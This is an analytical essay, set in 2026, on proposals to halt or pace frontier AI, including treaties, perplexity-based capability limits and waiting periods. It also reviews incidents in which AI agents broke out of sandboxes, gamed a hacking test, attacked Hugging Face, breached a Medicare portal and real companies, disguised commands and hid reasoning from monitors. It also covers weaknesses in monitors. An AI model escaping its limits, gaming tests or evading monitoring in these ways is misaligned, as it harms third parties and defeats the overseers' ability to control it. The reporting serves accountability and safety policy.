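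The Future of Life Institute's demand for proof is harder to meet. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a system must do, then prove mathematically that it will always do it. This works for some software, but the institute would need an exact definition of "controllable", which includes never resisting being turned off. A proof would also cover only what the engineers thought to specify. The institute hopes that AI will soon write new programs along with proofs that they behave as specified, and does not expect developers to prove that today's neural networks are controllable. So a system might one day pass, but probably not one built the way frontier models are now.

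MIRI's treaty leaves the details of its conditions open. They might include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods will work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. The treaty would make such evidence hard to collect. Researchers could study existing models and small new ones, but Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest problems to appear only in much more capable systems. Success on the permitted models might therefore not convince anyone that the same methods would work on the forbidden ones. MIRI's president has also doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether alignment research was making progress, so it is unclear who would decide that the conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt on these terms could last for decades.

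How strict the Statement on Superintelligence is depends on what "broad scientific consensus" means. The signatories don't say whose agreement counts or how much of it they need, and two of the most prominent seem to want different things. Stuart Russell, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A good safety case might satisfy him, although he would set a very low limit on the risk. According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, Bengio wrote beside his signature that scientists must work out how to design AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that hardly any technology meets.

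The vagueness probably helped the statement attract support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A precise test for safety might have lost many of them. The more than 200 people who called for international "red lines" in September 2025 were also unspecific. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that they wanted the lines in force by the end of 2026 but did not say what they should be.

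Defenders can reply that a consensus doesn't need an exact definition to be useful, and that a few dissenters wouldn't prevent a broad one. Governments have acted on climate change using reports that summarise what most scientists think, and Scholefield and colleagues describe efforts to do the same for AI. But somebody has to choose the scientists, and both companies and opponents of AI would have strong reasons to influence that choice. Public support is easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute's polling found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A later poll or a referendum could show that people had changed their minds.

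### Could anyone enforce a halt?

A halt would fail if a country or company could secretly ignore it. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could catch large violations because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms make. Countries would track new chips, find existing ones through sales records and power use, and station inspectors where companies operate them. They would also interview researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

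Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical way to check compliance, followed by satellite monitoring and inspections. Devices inside chips that report how people use the chips need more research. Their review also cites a study that found treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims, but work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. One proposal in the review would therefore require countries to restrict trade in AI products with any country that breaks the rules.

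Enforcement could get harder with time. Computing limits work less well if developers make a model more capable by letting it reason longer after training, as OpenAI began doing with its o-series. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would probably be enough if countries adopted it soon, but that new methods or secret state facilities could undermine it. They therefore argue against delaying a pause. Once a dangerous model has been trained, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

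The worry about rivals is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. This supports the moderates' case against stopping alone, but they conclude that nearly every country must join the pause. Countries that joined would put pressure on those that hadn't, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going further if necessary.

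They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to this, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as trust-building measures. In October 2026, the Trump administration still opposed binding rules that could hinder innovation, citing competition with China, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

The Future of Life Institute argues that countries have a selfish reason to stop, because an AI system that nobody can control is most dangerous to the country that builds it. That argument persuades only governments that believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control would see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead.

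Enforcement is also dangerous because governments could use the power to track chips and researchers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the current path is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit inspectors' powers and have several countries share control. These limits might not last through a halt of several decades.

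### What delay would cost

A long halt could also lead to more deaths from disease, if advanced AI would have found cures sooner. The Future of Life Institute replies that specialised tools can provide almost all of the benefits, and points to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold shows that specialised tools can do important science, but one success isn't enough to establish that they could do nearly everything a more general system could.

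The deaths a delay would allow can still be weighed against the risk it avoids. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a halt delays it by 20 years. The halt would then allow 200 million deaths, equal to 2.5% of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those 8 billion people, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and thinks a halt would remove most of it should support the halt, while someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it, unless specialised tools could prevent most of those deaths anyway or future generations count as well. If the tools prevented nine in ten of the deaths, the halt would allow 20 million, and lowering the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points would justify it.

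## Could developers agree on a capability limit that safety must catch up with?

A halt lasting decades is one way to give safety research time to catch up. In 2026 many people inside the AI companies argued for a milder approach they called pacing, in which development would continue more slowly. By November OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a specific version, in which developers agree on a level of capability that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better.

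### From a letter to a limit

In July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that the signatories came from all the major Western developers and included chief scientists and company founders.

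The letter left "pacing" undefined, and readers interpreted it differently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level, in one country or worldwide. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more cautious, because it is unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It recommends first identifying the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk, and giving companies incentives to shift resources only if they pass it.

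In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down immediately, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

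In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could therefore greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's researchers would dispute this, since they expect the hardest problems to appear only in stronger systems.

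His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on "unchecked" progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not say how to measure the progress that the second step would limit.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Amodei thought some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. But Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He saw international coordination as the clearest case where OpenAI would need official help. In early November he added that keeping people in control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress", The Tribune reported.

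### What OpenAI's chief scientist proposes

Jakub Pachocki, who had already called for voluntary slowdowns in September, outlined one possible form of such a constraint in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026.

1. Developers agree on shared measures of capability. One is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.
2. They set a first limit on those measures and commit not to build models beyond it.
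3. They agree on what they must achieve in understanding and monitoring AI before anyone crosses the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and are becoming less reliable.
4. Once they have achieved it, they set the next limit.

Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could help discover fundamental improvements in pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. If those improvements come quickly, models could become much more capable before anyone finds a better way to monitor them.

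Like a strict standard, the proposal would require developers to stop at a set capability level until they show that they can understand and monitor a model. But this falls short of showing that the risk is very low. A developer might pass with an excellent monitor but no reliable way to stop what it detects.

Pachocki leaves the most contentious details open. He gives no number for the limit. He doesn't define the milestone, say how to test whether a developer has reached it, or name anyone to verify the result or enforce the limit, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out, citing Reuters.

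These gaps matter because companies could accept the principle and mean very different things by it. Suppose a monitor must catch staged sabotage by a model that is trying to hide it. Developers might pass within months if the monitor must catch 80% of attempts, but they might never pass if it must catch 99.99%, including methods nobody has thought of, and the pause would then become indefinite.

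### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If every probability is one quarter, each logarithm is about −1.386, and so is their average. The perplexity is then exp(1.386), or 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

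The probabilities don't have to be equal. A model that gives one correct token a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. One very confident mistake can therefore raise perplexity a lot.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, for its models on a fixed sample of its internal code. The Vanguard USA reported most of the figures below, and a Japanese report on HeadTopics gave the Microsoft figure. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning.

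| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences add up over many tokens. A model at 0.76 assigns about 10 billion times more probability to a typical 100-token passage than a model at 0.99. Pachocki says that once OpenAI's models fell below 0.8, they showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

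OpenAI's chief scientist does not know which abilities would appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers would therefore have to set the limit without knowing which abilities appear just above it, or even whether dangerous ones appear slightly below it.

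### Why scores from different companies are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a model's perplexity. Suppose Developer A and Developer B have models that each give a short line of code a probability of 1 in 256. Developer A's model splits the line into four tokens, so its perplexity is 4, since 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. Developer B's model splits it into eight, so its perplexity is 2. A limit that applied once perplexity fell below 3 would stop Developer B and let Developer A continue, although their models predict the line equally well.

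Averaging over characters instead of tokens is a fairly simple fix for this problem. Choosing the test text is harder. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than poetry, so companies that train on different data can rank differently on different tests. OpenAI's sample also consists of its own code, which may be less similar to other models' training data.

Microsoft's AI division tested MAI-2 Base on the same data that OpenAI used and found that it scored close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So companies can compare models on a shared test, at least when they cooperate. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason to score badly, for instance by leaving text similar to the test out of its training data. An independent body could make this harder by choosing the test text and keeping it secret.

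OpenAI's own trend is also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

### How longer reasoning gets around the limit

Even a perfect comparison of perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before the training that teaches it to reason through problems. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard problems when it answers at once and 60% when it first writes out an hour's worth of reasoning. Its perplexity is the same in both cases because its predictions of the test code do not change.

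OpenAI's models show how large this gap can be. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. He thinks that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, the limit would have permitted most of that progress.

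Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a perplexity limit would now restrict OpenAI more. Companies could still respond by putting their effort into reasoning, which the limit doesn't cover. This is a good reason for Pachocki to want other measurements alongside perplexity. A second limit could cap a finished model's performance on difficult tasks when it has plenty of time, though these tests would have the weaknesses of any capability test, including that models can deliberately underperform.

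Perplexity does have one advantage over such tests. Developers routinely track a model's loss during pretraining, so an evaluator inside the company could see a run approaching the limit and stop it before the model was finished. A test of what a finished model can do would detect a breach only after the company had built the model.

### Why not limit computing power instead?

Existing rules and MIRI's draft treaty use the amount of computing in a training run, which is easier to check than capability. A regulator can estimate it before the run starts and compare it with the chips a company owns. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it "an imperfect proxy for risk", because some large models pose little danger and some small ones may pose a lot. It recommends using computing power as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

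Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap on computing power, as Scher and colleagues warned, whereas a perplexity limit would reflect such improvements in pretraining. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to computing power, but was not sure it was the right measure for pacing. Neither measure reflects the extra reasoning a model does after training.

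Anthropic has also moved toward capability thresholds. In June it proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. The Decoder reported that the company wanted to replace the computing threshold with measures of capability later. By November Amodei preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

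In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law covering the companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

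The other two principles are about speed. The first would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The second would block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

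The last principle is close to Pachocki's idea. The waiting period differs because it ends on a set date unless the agency extends it, even if no one has learned how to monitor the model.

Amodei also said that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reported that smaller research runs continue. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

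Anthropic is also trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this "a first small step" and an experiment, and said the company might lengthen the wait.

### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models when each model helps build the next. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. The rule would matter little while people take months to develop each model, but a great deal if AI cut that work to a few days.

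In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach the dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks safety research could use an extra year or two, so the 60-to-90-day wait he wants Congress to require might come close to providing it, but the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would not.

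A waiting period also slows only the progress that comes from AI helping to build AI, and the companies seem to differ on how much of their progress that is. After studying Anthropic from inside, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's help explained much of this. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 more to long-term investment in research and computing than to automation. If he is right, a waiting period would have slowed OpenAI less than a limit on capability.

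### Who would set the limit, and who would enforce it?

| Plan | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | When a developer may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | The rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government help | Not settled, though embedded evaluators would check compliance | Not stated |
| Pachocki's proposal | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | Developers together | Not stated | After a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
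| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors | Congress, with an agency able to extend it | The government | After 60 to 90 days, or longer |
| Amodei's proposed thresholds | Capability without matching safety | A qualified agency | Authorities able to block training or use | After safety and security have improved enough |
| Anthropic's trial | Use of a new frontier model to build its successors | Anthropic | Anthropic | After 14 days |

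Pachocki's version could start soonest, because it needs no new law if Altman is right about competition law. It is also the easiest to abandon. Amodei argues that the rules must become mandatory because one company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger the public. But passing a law takes time, and Pachocki expects the next big advances as early as 2027.

Companies also have different reasons to agree. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported Pachocki's initiative. His company's model scored 0.819, so it could improve a good deal before it reached any limit below OpenAI's 0.76. If OpenAI had to stop first, Microsoft could catch up. This suggests that a limit will appeal most to companies that are some way from it, though it doesn't make Suleyman's support insincere. For OpenAI, a limit far below its current score wouldn't restrict it for now and would protect nobody, while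 a close one would mean giving up its lead.

No other developer had committed to a perplexity limit when Pachocki published his essay. Altman backed the limit and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for releasing more information than Anthropic had. Even if the limit never takes effect, the published scores let outsiders follow OpenAI's pretraining in a way they could not before.

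Foreign developers are harder to include. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a Chinese developer might reach a limit that bound only American companies in less than a year. He would use export controls on chips to keep the lead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined, because Amodei's other reasons for continuing have nothing to do with China.

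Mowshowitz's more practical worry is that companies could comply with the proposed law only on paper. Anthropic already has one safety framework written for SB 53 and another it treats as its real policy, so he expects companies could also write risk reports to satisfy a regulator. A numerical limit would be harder to meet through paperwork alone, which is an argument for adding something like Pachocki's measure to Amodei's law.

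Other critics think pacing serves the companies that propose it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the companies already there. This objection applies more to a badly designed limit than to the idea of a limit. A capability limit stops the leaders first and leaves smaller rivals free to approach it, but expensive audits and tests could keep those rivals out if developers had to complete them well below the limit. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies.

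Supporters of a ban object that all these plans assume developers will eventually cross the limit. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Pachocki's limit would have the same effect as a ban until someone could pass the monitoring test, but he and Casar would then disagree about whether that developer could cross the limit.

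## Did practice in 2026 meet either standard?

Amodei and Pachocki published their plans after a summer in which developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The incidents and the companies' responses are better evidence of conduct than any safety framework. The incidents became public too late to be included in the latest AI Safety Index.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't mean other developers were safer. Anthropic found its breaches only by searching old test records, so a company that has never searched its own may have had similar incidents without knowing.

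### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a shared service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

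METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

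The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they worked out how to generate the hidden codes, but they expected the scoring program to reject any code obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Impossible tasks made this worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents could not succeed honestly, they usually kept trying other methods instead of giving up.

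OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had. When the agents' activity crashed the installation service on 4 July, the people leading the security response did not know about the board. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

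Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an intrusion by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when the agents were taking over one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

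OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

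### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three breaches that turned up, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to escape from anything.

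They responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It got into a database and extracted login details. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it kept going.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
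- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The last case is encouraging because it involved the newest model. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that it did not set up as a comparison, and says that even this model went too far before stopping.

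Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the breach. Anthropic was slow to investigate, but it acted quickly once its review began on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified all three breaches by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It promised to monitor its tests more closely and check outside suppliers more strictly.

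### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI asked a model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a government system belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and wrote files, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

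The model got in on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing past incidents. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that giving partial information early was better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The company promised immediate notification in future and is reviewing its agents' activity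 back to November 2025. Australia set up a task force and is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents.

Besides the Medicare case, another late disclosure involved OpenAI's agents, which had turned a wiki site into a message board for sharing tips on cheating in tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it in September, and did not say when it had found out. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as conceding that its disclosure practices "need to expand". OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

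That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't excuse the delay over Medicare. OpenAI came forward within a day of linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced. It took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, which had noticed nothing. Anthropic's victims had not noticed either, but Anthropic notified them within three days of identifying the last breach, without waiting for a common standard.

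### What the companies held back

OpenAI's first known pause of the year came before the Hugging Face attack. After a model that could work alone for long periods repeatedly got around restrictions, the company stopped using it internally. Staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack. It instead followed conflicting instructions in the project's files, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that can interrupt a session.

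OpenAI concluded that limited, monitored use had worked because it revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed. It published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its agents to Hugging Face. The new monitoring may well have worked where OpenAI used it, but the hacking tests had no comparable protection.

A larger pause followed the attack. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Other research continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* cites two reasons for the pause, the attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run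 restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and began a restricted release on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the model's full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is roughly what a moderate standard requires when a model crosses a capability threshold.

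On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Around the same time it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

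That pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and some got out of sandboxes and onto the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they used. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's claim to have found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

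OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the model did not stop OpenAI from building a more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

Anthropic's pauses are harder to date. It stopped its cyber evaluations, and it is not clear when they fully resumed. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had replaced its general promise to pause with weaker ones in February, so no firm commitment required it to stop. Its delay of the next model's pretraining until January is the only major pause known to be still in force in early December.

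OpenAI says its summer measures caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. But its two general training pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume each time.

### The companies' own verdicts, and who checked them

OpenAI said that its models' behaviour "fell well short" of what it wanted and called the attack a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Anthropic judged its models less harshly. It considered its breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had wrongly told Claude that the environment was a simulation. But it also said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the malicious package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about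 its surroundings.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except in the cases identified in the text.

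The investigators had unusually good access to what the agents did. With the help of AI, they read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. But they could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. The AI tools that did much of the reading were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

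METR's review did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents, its investigation or its planned fixes. METR can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's explanation of why it took so long to stop them. METR stands by its findings, but admitted that while editing it had considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It depends on such invitations, whereas air-crash investigators do not need one from the airline.

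METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder reported that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Anthropic arranged for METR to review its breaches too, but was still planning that review at the end of August, so the verdict of operational failure was then solely Anthropic's own.

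The same problem affects the risk ratings developers publish with new models. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A reader can't confirm that judgment without seeing the evidence and knowing how much help would cross the threshold.

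Outside checks on such judgments are becoming more common. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* presents this review as an example for other companies. In February and March, METR also ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

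A further review was less reassuring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

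Some employees are also less confident than their companies sound in public. In late November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some unreleased models had reportedly shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving monitors misleading explanations. Some researchers questioned whether to train even more capable models before safety methods improve. These are second-hand claims from unnamed people, so they can't establish how dangerous the models are, but they are consistent with AISI's finding that models are getting harder to monitor.

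### The record against both standards

The table judges OpenAI and Anthropic on the evidence up to early December.

| Item | Moderate standard | Strict standard | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mostly met: both test extensively for dangerous abilities | Not met: tests missed behaviour that appeared in internal use | Trials showing how much the newest models help novices |
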